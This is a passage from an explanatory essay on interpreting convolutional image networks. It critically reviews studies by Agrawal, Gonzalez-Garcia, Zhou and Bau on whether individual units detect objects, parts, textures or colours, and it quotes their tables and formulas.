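|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 30 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 25 |
| Dog | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 10 | 35 |
| Boat | 15 | 80 |
| Bird | 20 | 80 |

Most classes needed 30 to 40 units to reach 90 per cent of the full AP. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the fifth layer is mostly a distributed code, with a few units that resemble grandmother cells. Both patterns can occur in the same class. For bicycles, a single unit provides half of the full AP, but it takes 30 to reach 90 per cent.

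The single unit for people is weaker evidence of class selectivity than it looks, because a random unit would already score about 38 AP, and half of the full AP is at most 50. For boats, a random unit would score only about 2, so nearly all of the performance has to come from information about boats.

These counts are also rough. Agrawal and colleagues tried no sizes between 50 and 80, so "80" for boats means that 50 units were too few and 80 were enough. They did not search for the best set of each size, either. If fifteen units carry similar information about dogs, an SVM may spread its weight across them, making each look less important than it would on its own. A unit can also get a large weight because its activations are usually small. A better choice of units might perform as well with fewer, so the counts are best read as upper limits.

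Fine-tuning concentrated the information much more in fc7 than in the fifth layer. Before it, a typical class needed about 36 of fc7's 4096 units to reach 90 per cent of full AP. Afterwards it needed about 8, and 18 of the 20 classes reached half of full AP with a single unit. This is unsurprising in the last layer before the class scores, but it makes the fifth layer's counts more informative. There, boats needed 80 units both before and after fine-tuning, and the number needed for people fell from 15 to 10.

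### Do different classes use different units?

Agrawal and colleagues also took the 50 units with the largest weights for each class and counted how many each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 units out of 256 would share about ten, or 19.5 per cent (50/256). They report little overlap between classes, though related classes were more likely to share units. They take this as further evidence of a distributed code.

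The inference is doubtful because low overlap doesn't show whether the units in a group are useful individually or only in combination. Overlap would be zero if each class had a separate set of units, which most people would call specialisation, and high if all classes used the same units in different combinations, as in a textbook distributed code.

The average overlap also could not fall far below chance. Twenty classes with 50 units each fill 1000 places from only 256 units, so the average unit must appear in about four sets. Even with the least possible overlap, the average pair of sets would share 15.4 per cent of their units. An average near the chance level of 19.5 per cent would therefore be close to the minimum. It would be evidence against a common pool of units that matter for every class, but it could not show that each class has units that matter for no other class.

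A unit shared by two classes may also affect their scores differently. The ranking ignores the sign of the weights, so a unit that fires on cats could rank high for cats because it raises their score, and for dogs because it lowers theirs. Some of the overlap between related classes may therefore come from units that help distinguish them.

The number of units needed is better evidence for a distributed code than the overlap is. Together, they suggest that most classes depend on a group of several dozen units, and that these groups are partly specialised by class.

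### Removing magnitude and position

An activation in the fifth layer carries three kinds of information: which unit fired, how strongly, and where in the image. Agrawal and colleagues removed the strength or the position from every unit in the layer at once and trained linear classifiers on what was left. (Removing a single unit is a different experiment.)

To remove magnitude, they replaced every positive activation with 1 and left the zeros unchanged. To remove position, they kept only the highest of each channel's 36 activations. They also tried shuffling the positions differently for each image, while keeping all the activations at each position together. The classification task was to decide whether a photograph contains an object of a given class, without locating it.

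| Fifth-layer features | Detection (mAP) | Classification (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.6 | 65.6 |
| Magnitude removed | 45.7 | 60.8 |
| Only each channel's maximum kept | 25.4 | 62.5 |
| Positions shuffled | not reported | 59.5 |

Position matters far more for detection than for classification. A channel that responds to dog faces may have the same maximum for a region that contains a whole dog as for one that cuts off its hind legs. Either region shows that there is a dog, which is enough for classification. A detector also has to prefer the box that fits, and knowing whether the face is near the edge of the region or well inside it helps with that.

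Part of the drop in detection may come from having fewer features, because keeping only the maximum also reduces them from 9216 numbers to 256. Shuffling keeps all 9216 and would help to separate the two effects, but Agrawal and colleagues report it only for classification. They repeated the classification test on ImageNet, in case 20 classes had made the task too easy, and accuracy fell only from 43.2 to 41.5 per cent when they kept just the maxima.

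They describe the loss from removing magnitude as negligible. That is fair for detection, which lost 1.9 points, and for classification with fc6 or fc7, which lost less than half a point, but less fair for classification with the fifth layer, which lost 4.8. Much of the performance remains partly because only about 28 per cent of the fifth layer's activations are above zero, so whether a unit fires at all is informative. In the first layer, where 87.5 per cent are above zero, removing magnitude cut classification from 25.1 to 17.7.

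A linear classifier can detect objects almost as well when it treats a unit's weakest and strongest responses as identical, which is another reason to be wary of top-ranked images. Much of what a unit contributes to detection must therefore lie in the ordinary activations that those images leave out. However, Agrawal and colleagues trained new classifiers for each condition, so this result shows what information the activations contain, not how the network's own upper layers use it.

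### Textures and materials

The AP and entropy tests measure selectivity only for VOC's 20 object classes. A unit that responded perfectly to dots, whether on a dress, a dog or a sofa, would activate for many classes, so its entropy would be high and its AP low for every class. A unit that fired at random would get similar scores.

The same problem affects units that detect concepts outside the 20 classes. VOC has no class for text, so a unit that found every piece of writing in the photographs would also look unselective. Of the six units that Girshick and colleagues pictured, only the one for people matches a VOC class directly. Agrawal and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that few fifth-layer units are dedicated to a VOC class, but their results don't show how many of the others respond to textures or materials.

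One remedy is to measure other properties separately. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, gave each unit of VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, one score for class and another for colour. For the colour score, they averaged the image patches that activated the unit most, giving more weight to stronger activations, and measured how far the colours in the average were from grey. If the patches have different colours, the average is greyish and the score is low.

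Rafegas and colleagues found colour-selective units throughout the network, including one in the fourth layer that responds to red mushrooms. Colour also matters to the network as a whole, since its error rate rose from 27.5 to 51.1 per cent when they converted the photographs to greyscale. But they compute both scores from at most 100 of the patches that activate each unit most, so we can't tell from a high colour score whether a unit responds to most red things or only to those few.

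## Counting parts, colours and textures among a detector's 256 units

A unit that responded to every wheel in VOC would score poorly in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, because cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes all have wheels. Finding such a unit requires labels for the parts of objects. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) used such labels to study the 256 fifth-layer units of an AlexNet fine-tuned for detection, the same kind of network as in R-CNN. They also asked people what each unit responded to, which let them count units for colours and textures as well as parts, and they removed units to find out which ones the network depended on.

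### Turning a unit into a part detector

The labels come from PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people outlined the parts of objects in the VOC 2010 photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues drew a box around each outline. They merged labels that differ only in position, such as front-left and back-left car wheels. They dropped parts that averaged 15 pixels or less across, such as eyebrows, and parts with ten or fewer examples. This left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object.

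They fed the network one object at a time, using the labelled box plus a small margin and warping it as R-CNN does. To test units on cow heads, they used only boxes that contained cows. They counted every local peak in a unit's activation map, however weak, as a detection. The activation was the detection's score, and the receptive field was its box.

Receptive fields make poor part boxes. They are always square, and in the fifth layer they cover most of the object. For each combination of a unit and a part, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained a regressor, a linear formula that moves and reshapes the box. Its inputs are the position of the peak and the 3×3 block of activations around it. Its outputs are a horizontal shift, a vertical shift, a width and a height. For each output, training finds the weights w that minimise

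Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>k</sub> (t<sub>k</sub> − w · γ<sub>k</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where γ<sub>k</sub> is the list of inputs for the k-th training peak, t<sub>k</sub> is the correct output and a<sub>k</sub> is the activation at the peak, so that strong responses count for more. The reasoning is that a unit which always fires just below an ear still carries information about where the ear is, and deserves credit for it.

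A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled part is at least 0.4, a slightly more lenient threshold than VOC's. Each unit then gets an AP for each part.

One unit may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for good combinations of units. There are far too many combinations of 256 units to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random combinations of about five units each and scores each by the AP of its pooled detections. It then mixes the better combinations, changes a few units at random, and repeats the process for 100 generations. Ten separate runs for car wheels all reached an AP of about 39.4, so the search seems stable.

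Averaged over the 105 parts, the fifth layer scored as follows.

| Detector for each part | mAP |
|---|---|
| Best single unit, no regressor | 6.1 |
| Best single unit, with regressor | 19.0 |
| Units with the highest individual APs, pooled | 18.8 |
| Combination chosen by the genetic algorithm | 24.2 |

The set of units in the third row is as large as the set in the fourth but scores no better than a single unit. The units with the highest individual APs often respond to the same view of a part, so combining them adds false positives and finds few new examples.

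The regressor triples the score of the best single unit, but it is unclear how much of that score is due to the unit. Each object fills the frame, so the regressor can probably predict where a torso should be from the position of a peak in the unit's response. In the first version of the paper, the best of the first layer's edge and colour units, with a regressor, scored 73.0 AP for bottle bodies, 48.7 for horse torsos and 43.1 for cow torsos. These results suggest that when a part takes up most of the object, a high AP is weak evidence of what the unit responds to.

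### Thirty-four parts or seventy-one

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as present in the network if the best fifth-layer combination scores above 30 AP, a threshold they call generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 pass. (The first version of the paper also counted 34, but out of 123, because it included tiny and rare parts.) If they require only that the combination find more than half of the part's examples, 71 pass.

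The criteria differ because recall ignores false alarms. Suppose the photographs contain 100 cow ears. One combination of units outputs 1000 boxes, of which 60 fit an ear, spread evenly through the ranking. It passes on recall, at 60 per cent, but its precision is only 6 per cent and its AP is about 4. Another combination outputs 50 boxes, of which 40 fit an ear. It passes on AP, at about 32, but fails on recall because it finds only 40 per cent of the ears.

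At least 37 parts passed on recall but failed on AP. For these parts, the network has units that fire on most examples but also on many other things. The recall criterion is also easy to meet, because every peak counts and a combination typically pools the peaks of a dozen or more units. The AP count is therefore the better measure of selectivity, and it is low even though the test favoured the units by using only objects of the right class, in correctly placed boxes, from photographs the network was trained on.

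Single units differ a lot in how well they detect parts. In the first version's results, the genetic algorithm chose one unit for human heads, with an AP of 58.2, and found no other units that improved on it. For cow heads, the best single unit scored 24.6, and it took 34 units to reach 41.7. The human-head result is consistent with the first row of R-CNN's pictures, but it doesn't show whether the unit in that row responds to people or to faces, because a regressor could also place a box on the head when a unit responds to the neck and shoulders.

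AP tends to be higher for larger parts, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its average size relative to the object. Horse torsos have an AP of 72.3 and horse ears 6.6. Some of this difference comes from the scoring rule. If a torso fills 60 per cent of the object's box, a detection covering the whole box has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as correct. For an ear 20 pixels square, a box of the right size but 10 pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as wrong.

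Part size does not fully explain the scores, though. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and human heads score around 60 despite taking up only about a fifth of the object. A regressor probably couldn't achieve that without units that respond to something on or near the part.

### Training for other tasks

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran the same test on networks trained in other ways to see whether these units depend on training for detection. The table gives the mAP of the best combinations in each layer. VGG-16 is a deeper network whose convolutional layers form five blocks, and its figures are for the last layer in each of blocks three to five.

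| Network and training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet classification then detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet classification | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scene recognition | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet, detection without pre-training | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classification then detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classification | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

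For AlexNet, fine-tuning for detection added only 1.0 point in the fifth layer, and the third and fourth layers scored slightly lower afterwards. This supports the view that a detector's fifth-layer units come largely from classification training. Even that small gain may be overstated, since the fine-tuned network had trained on the test photographs and the classifier had not. VGG-16 gained 4.0 points, so the AlexNet result may not extend to deeper detectors.

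The network trained on scenes scored 6.1 points below the detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that networks learn parts to the degree that their task requires them, and that water and sky are more useful than wheels for recognising a beach. This is plausible, but the gap may have other causes. The scene network had learned from wide views with many objects in them, so a single warped cow filling the frame was unfamiliar. Training data also matters, since an AlexNet trained for detection on VOC alone, a small dataset, scored no better than the scene network.

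### Asking people to name the units

Part labels can show how many of the labelled parts have a unit that responds to them. They can't show how many of the 256 units respond to parts, because a unit that matches no label might respond to a part that PASCAL-Part does not label, such as a door handle, or to a colour. So Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also used human judgement.

For each of the 256 units and each of the 16 classes, an annotator saw the ten objects of that class that activated the unit most, with the areas of high activation highlighted. If the highlights covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator classified it as a part, as background or as something else, and typed in a name. This came to 4096 questions.

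| Answer | Share of units, average class | Approximate number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 7% | 18 |
| Background | 3% | 8 |
| Something else | 10% | 26 |
| Nothing consistent | 78% | 200 |

(For the remaining 2 per cent or so, the annotators were unsure.)

The two annotators, both experts, divided the classes between them. Each also judged one of the other's classes, and they gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. But most answers were "nothing consistent", so even two people answering at random in the proportions above would agree about 62 per cent of the time. The judgements are informative, but small differences between the percentages are weak evidence.

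The figure of 7 per cent is for one class at a time. Gonzalez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (2017), presents the same study and adds that 131 of the 256 units (51 per cent) respond to a part in at least one of the 16 classes. The two figures are compatible because a unit can respond to legs in photographs of horses and to nothing recognisable in photographs of buses.

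The 51 per cent figure is generous because each unit had sixteen chances to qualify. If qualifying for one class were independent of qualifying for the others, about 176 units would have qualified at least once. The actual number is lower, so units that respond to parts tend to do so in several classes.

### How many respond to colour or texture?

Within the "something else" group, colours and textures were the most common answers. The group also included pieces of parts, such as the area between a dog's eyes and nose, and assemblies of parts, such as a bird's legs and beak. One unit responded to the tops of trains and the sky above them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues don't give separate figures for colours and textures, so we can say only that annotators assigned them fewer than 10 per cent of the units for an average class.

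The categories complicate the count. Grass and road counted as background, though both are also textures. Materials had no category of their own, so a unit that responded to shiny metal could have gone under "something else" or under the name of the shiny part.

The procedure also favours parts over textures. Annotators saw one kind of object at a time, and within a single class a texture often appears on the same part every time. A unit that responds to any grid of lines would highlight the grille in photographs of cars and the windows in photographs of trains, and an annotator could reasonably name a part in both cases. The annotators did report units for car grilles and train windows, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both have a characteristic grid pattern. They suggest that other parts stand out because of simple shapes, such as a cone for the nose of an aeroplane and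 a semicircle for a car's fender. The same ambiguity affects the unit that Bau and colleagues could label either "windows" or "chequered". Some of the 18 part units per class may therefore be responding to a texture or shape rather than to the part itself.

Comparing a unit's labels across classes helps to resolve this. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that a unit that fires on grass does so for most classes photographed outdoors, and that colour units are often just as consistent, as expected of units that respond to an appearance regardless of the object. Part units had less consistent labels. Some responded to the same part across classes, including one that fired on the legs of cows, sheep and horses, while others responded to different parts in different classes.

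### Wheels, legs and paws

One unit responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws in photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think it responds to several kinds of stimulus, possibly because of some higher-order feature that people don't notice. A unit that responds strongly to two or more apparently unrelated things is a mixed unit, which many papers call polysemantic.

Wheels, legs and paws are all places where an object meets the ground, so the unit may be responding to a dark, narrow shape with a flat surface beneath it. If so, it has a single preference that people label with different names. One could test this with photographs of table legs, which should activate the unit, and of wheels hanging on a wall, which should not.

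The unit may also be less mixed than its three labels suggest. The annotators always saw the ten cat images that activated the unit most, even if none activated it strongly. A unit that fires strongly on wheels and only faintly on paws would still get the label "paw", because paws would be the brightest areas in those images. Comparing activations across classes would show whether all three responses are strong.

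A single ranked list for all classes, like the ones in the R-CNN paper, has the opposite weakness. If wheels produced the highest activations, they could fill all 16 places, and the unit would seem to respond only to wheels.

### Why people found more parts

The annotators named 59 of the 105 labelled parts, compared with the 34 that passed on AP. They also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including bicycle spokes and bottle necks.

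Of the 34 parts that passed on AP, 24 were also among the annotators' answers. Most of the other ten were missing because of how people name things. Four were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "back" and "belly". Another four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are views rather than parts. The last two were the bottle's body and the aeroplane's stern.

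Only the annotators found the remaining 35 labelled parts. A unit passes with an annotator if it highlights ears in seven of its ten strongest responses to cats. To pass on AP, the units have to detect ears on the other cats too, fit a box to each ear, and avoid firing on noses and paws. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why researchers such as Zeiler and Fergus, who looked at strong responses in a few images, concluded that units correspond to parts. The counts quantify Agrawal and colleagues' point about the ten top-ranked cats.

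### Removing units

None of this shows whether the network needs the units that people can name. To test that, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran every image through the network with all units intact, then again with one unit's activation map set to zero. The effect of unit j on a class is

δ<sub>j</sub> = (1/|I|) Σ<sub>i</sub> (s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>)

where I is the set of images of that class, s<sub>i</sub> is the network's score for the correct class on image i, and s<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup> is the score without unit j. They call a unit discriminative for a class if δ<sub>j</sub> is more than twice the standard deviation of δ over all 256 units.

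On average, 9 of the 256 units were discriminative for a class, and cars had 7. The number depends heavily on the threshold. About six units would exceed it if the effects followed a bell curve around zero. Across the 16 classes, there were 105 different discriminative units. Drawing nine units at random for each class would produce about 112, so the low overlap between classes is only weak evidence of specialisation.

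Removing units in groups is more informative. For each class, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed all the discriminative units together, and in a separate run removed all the other units. With every unit in place, the mean score for the correct class was 69.2.

| Units that remain | Drop in score | Score left |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | none | 69.2 |
| The 9 or so discriminative units | 28.8 | 40.4 |
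| The other 247 or so | 48.6 | 20.6 |

Nine of the 256 units keep 58 per cent of the original score on their own, while the other 247 together keep 30 per cent. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a few discriminative units have much more influence than all the rest combined.

Hardly any of the 247 units has a noticeable effect alone, but removing them all lowers the score by 28.8 points. Many may be partly redundant, as Zhou and colleagues' 15 dog units might be. The drops from removing each group add up to 77.4 points, more than the original score, so the two groups can't be contributing independently. Some of the score depends on having units from both.

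The comparison favours the nine units in one respect, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose them for their large effects. Removing nine units at random would have been a useful control.

Zeroing also gives the upper layers inputs they were not trained to handle. A map of zeros is normal for a unit that finds nothing in an image, but unusual for a wheel unit when the image shows a car. Probably no training image left 247 of the 256 units at zero. The fully connected layers learned their weights for a much larger total input, so the 40.4 may reflect their reaction to an unfamiliar input as much as the information in the nine units. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by training new classifiers.

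The score is also limited to classification, because the network received correctly placed boxes. A unit could be important for choosing the right box without affecting the class score. Agrawal and colleagues' results on position make this plausible for fifth-layer units.

### Units that lower the score

Some units have a negative effect, which means that removing them raises the score for the correct class. Gonzalez-Garcia calls this a strange phenomenon in the thesis and suggests that such a unit may respond to a feature more typical of another class. For example, a unit might fire on an ear shape that is common in cats and rare in dogs. When a dog has such ears, the unit raises the score for "cat", so the network is more confident that the animal is a dog once the unit is removed.

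The thesis proposes using this to improve accuracy by switching off the units that harm each class. But choosing which units to switch off requires knowing the class, which is what the network is meant to predict. The phenomenon still matters for interpreting units. The ear unit in this example would have a good label, but its effect on the score would be positive for most cats and negative for some dogs.

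### Which units matter?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then looked up what the annotators had written about the discriminative units.

| Annotators' answer | All units | Discriminative units |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing consistent | 78% | 18% |

Units that respond to parts are strongly over-represented among discriminative units. About one in five of a class's part units is discriminative, compared with fewer than one in a hundred units that nobody could name. The share depends on what counts as a part unit. It was about 60 per cent in the first version of the paper, which used a threshold of 30 AP instead of human judgement.

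The same figures show that most part units are not discriminative. Of the 18 or so for an average class, about 14 can go, one at a time, without much effect on the score. A name for a unit is therefore a reason to suspect that it matters, but a weak one. (Researchers disagree about whether even this much holds for image classifiers.)

The "something else" row is the closest the study comes to measuring the importance of textures. Colours and textures were the most common answers in this group among all units, but pieces of parts and assemblies made up most of it among discriminative units. This suggests that the network relies less on any single colour or texture unit than on units for parts and pieces of parts. The evidence is weak, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues don't give a breakdown, and if a texture excites many units, the network could still represent it without any one of those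 units.

The discriminative units respond to different parts in different classes. For bicycles, they fire on the wheels, and some only on the bottom of the wheel. For cats, most of them fire on the head. For horses, they fire mostly on the body and legs, with very few on the head. For cars, their responses are spread over the whole vehicle.

### Blacking out parts of the image

As a check on the unit removals, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out one part at a time in the photographs, leaving all units intact, and again measured the drop in the score for the correct class. The outline of the missing part remained visible, so the network could still get some information from its shape.

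The results agreed with what the discriminative units respond to. Wheels were the only part that mattered much for bicycles, and heads mattered a lot for cats. Similar classes could depend on different parts. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is because bus wheels are often hidden in the VOC photographs. Torsos mattered more for horses and cows than for cats and dogs. Photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body, and dogs' torsos vary more between breeds than horses' do.

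Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also report that units tend to be better at detecting the parts that matter more to the score, with a correlation of 0.65 between the drop in score and the AP. They take this as evidence that networks develop units for the parts they need.

Part size explains most of that correlation, however. Blacking out a large part removes more of the image, and the drop correlates with size at 0.87. AP also correlates with size, at 0.7. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives

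(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>)(1 − 0.87<sup>2</sup>)) ≈ 0.12

so among parts of similar size, there is almost no relation left between how much a part matters and how well the units detect it. The better evidence for the idea comes from the exceptions to the size rule. Bicycle wheels are small compared with torsos, the network depends on them to recognise bicycles, and they are among the parts that its units detect best.

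## Network Dissection: labelling every unit as object, part, material, texture or colour

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had labels for parts but none for textures, colours or materials, so they could not score a unit that responds to dots the way they scored one that responds to wheels. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses labels for all four. It grew out of an earlier study in which people named the units by hand.

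### Naming units by hand

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared two AlexNets, one trained to recognise the object categories of ImageNet and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, an online worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the active region. The worker described what the images had in common, marked those that didn't fit, and assigned the description to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check for careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images that the unit did not respond to.

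About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a description that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Among these, colours and simple elements were common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though its training labels included no objects. In the scene network, the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how many kinds of scene the object identifies best (0.84) than with how often it appears in scene photographs (0.54).

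In the scene network's pooled fifth layer, 115 of the 256 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units had not finished learning, or that they represent scenes through textures or parts. The six groups don't show how many are texture units, partly because grass and road are in the group for regions and surfaces.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with a collection of labelled images called Broden, which merges five existing datasets and adds colour names.

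| Category | Where the labels come from | Images per label, on average | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | a program that names each pixel's colour | 59,250 | 11 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |

Object, part and material labels apply to outlined regions of an image, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

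The method then takes five steps for each unit k:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T<sub>k</sub> that the unit exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the maps.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. The pixels at or above T<sub>k</sub> form the unit's mask, M<sub>k</sub>(x).
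4. Compare the mask with L<sub>c</sub>(x), the pixels that have label c, for every concept c:

IoU<sub>k,c</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> |M<sub>k</sub>(x) ∩ L<sub>c</sub>(x)| / Σ<sub>x</sub> |M<sub>k</sub>(x) ∪ L<sub>c</sub>(x)|

5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

The sums in step 4 include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. A unit's score for "dotted" therefore depends only on images with a texture label.

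Suppose a unit responds to dog faces and dots, like the second one in R-CNN's pictures, and the collection has 100 photographs with object labels and 20 texture images, each of 10,000 pixels. The unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the 1.2 million pixels, or 6,000, with 4,000 in the photographs and 2,000 in the texture images.

| Concept | Mask pixels counted | Pixels with the label | Shared | IoU |
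|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 / 21,000 = 0.14 |
| Dotted | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 / 20,500 = 0.07 |
| Brown | 6,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 / 102,000 = 0.039 |

"Dog" and "dotted" both pass the threshold. "Brown" just fails, although two thirds of the mask is brown. The unit gets only the label "dog", so it counts as one object unit and the totals omit its response to dots.

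### Counts by layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) wrote a longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. In it, they counted how many units in each layer of the Places network had a description written by one group of people and confirmed by another.

| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
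| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Confirmed units / all units | 57/96 | 126/256 | 247/384 | 258/384 | 194/256 |

Colours and textures make up 96 per cent of the confirmed units in the first layer, 78 per cent in the second and 18 per cent in the fifth. Objects make up 59 per cent of those in the fifth. The fourth layer has the most texture units, so objects do not steadily replace textures from layer to layer. Materials are rare in every layer.

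MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues developed the method, publishes the algorithm's label and IoU for each of the 256 units in the fifth layer. Of these, 99 pass the 0.04 threshold: 51 for objects, 36 for textures, 5 for scenes, 4 for parts, 2 for materials and 1 for a colour. Textures account for 36 per cent of the units that the algorithm labels, but only 12 per cent of those that people described.

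The object count also depends on what one calls an object. Fifteen of the 51 object units are labelled grass, road, water, sea, sidewalk or floor, which Zhou and colleagues' workers in 2014 could have put under regions and surfaces. Without those units, the list has 36 object units, the same as the number of texture units.

The network trained on ImageNet is closer to R-CNN's. Zhou, Bau and Torralba count 49 object units in its fifth layer in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. These units cover 21 kinds of object, most often dogs. They count 81 object units for AlexNet trained on Places, but the published list has 51, so these totals seem to vary with the training run or the version of the labels.

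### Does IoU treat textures and objects alike?

Network Dissection does not label every unit, partly because a unit's mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of the pixels. If a concept covers a larger share p of them, even a unit that never fires outside the concept can score at most 0.005/p. The highest possible score is 0.10 for a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, and a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent can't reach the threshold of 0.04.

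This limit affects colours most. Each pixel in the collection has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9 per cent of the pixels, and a unit's IoU with it can be at most 0.055. MIT CSAIL's list has only one colour unit, but this is therefore weak evidence that few units in the fifth layer respond to colour.

Zhou and colleagues tried other thresholds in step 2, from 0.25 to 4 per cent of positions. Looser thresholds produced more colour and texture labels. For example, a "painting" unit and a "horse" unit were both relabelled "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it reveals the more specific preference. The scoring method causes some of the shift, since a 4 per cent mask raises the highest score an average colour can reach from 0.055 to 0.44. But the horse unit's weaker activations do fall on brown things in general. Agrawal and colleagues' experiment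 on removing magnitude also suggests that weaker activations carry much of the information a detector uses.

Textures have a different problem, because Broden labels them only in images that show little else. If a unit fires on a spotted dress in a street photograph, that does not raise its score for "dotted". In an image labelled "dotted", firing anywhere counts as a match, whereas a dog unit's score drops if it fires on the sofa next to the dog.

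The restriction in step 4 also makes texture labels easy to get. Texture images make up roughly a tenth of Broden, so the mask of a unit that fires on every kind of texture image, and on nothing else, would cover about 5 per cent of their pixels. Each of the 47 textures covers about 2 per cent. To pass 0.04 for "zigzagged", the unit needs only 5 or 6 per cent of its mask to fall on zigzags, which is less than three times the share expected by chance. For an object that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels in ordinary photographs, a unit would need about fifteen times the chance share. A unit that responds to almost any repeating pattern could therefore be labelled with one specific texture.

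People's judgements of the labels fit this explanation. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the algorithm had supplied the phrase. For the fifth layer, they accepted the following shares of the phrases.

| Type of unit | Units | Human-written descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
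|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |

For the 23 texture units, raters accepted 22 of the human descriptions but only 9 of the algorithm's labels, so people evidently have no trouble recognising texture units in this layer. They have some trouble in the first layer, where raters accepted 68 per cent of the human descriptions and 26 per cent of the algorithm's labels. The algorithm may be right that a unit responds to a pattern but wrong about which one, so I would trust its total for textures more than any particular texture label, though I wouldn't trust either very much.

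### Rotating the units

A label reveals little about a unit if a random mixture of the layer's channels would get one just as easily. Earlier research had reported that random mixtures look as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the fifth layer of the Places network.

Zhou and colleagues drew a random rotation Q, a 256×256 matrix that turns the 256 activations f(x) at each position into 256 new ones, Qf(x). Each new channel is a weighted sum of all the old ones. They labelled the new channels in the same way and found 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

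The rotation loses no information, and Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can also learn from the rotated channels. They froze a Places network up to its pooled fifth layer, then reset and retrained the fully connected layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original channels and to 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

The random rotation test is good evidence that the network's own channels match nameable concepts far better than random directions do, and that the network's accuracy doesn't depend on this match. But a random rotation mixes all 256 channels at once, so the test doesn't show whether a well-chosen mixture of two or three channels would match a concept better than any single channel.

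The rotated channels also show that top-ranked images can be misleading. The best mixture for "head" had top images that looked consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit.

### What training does to textures

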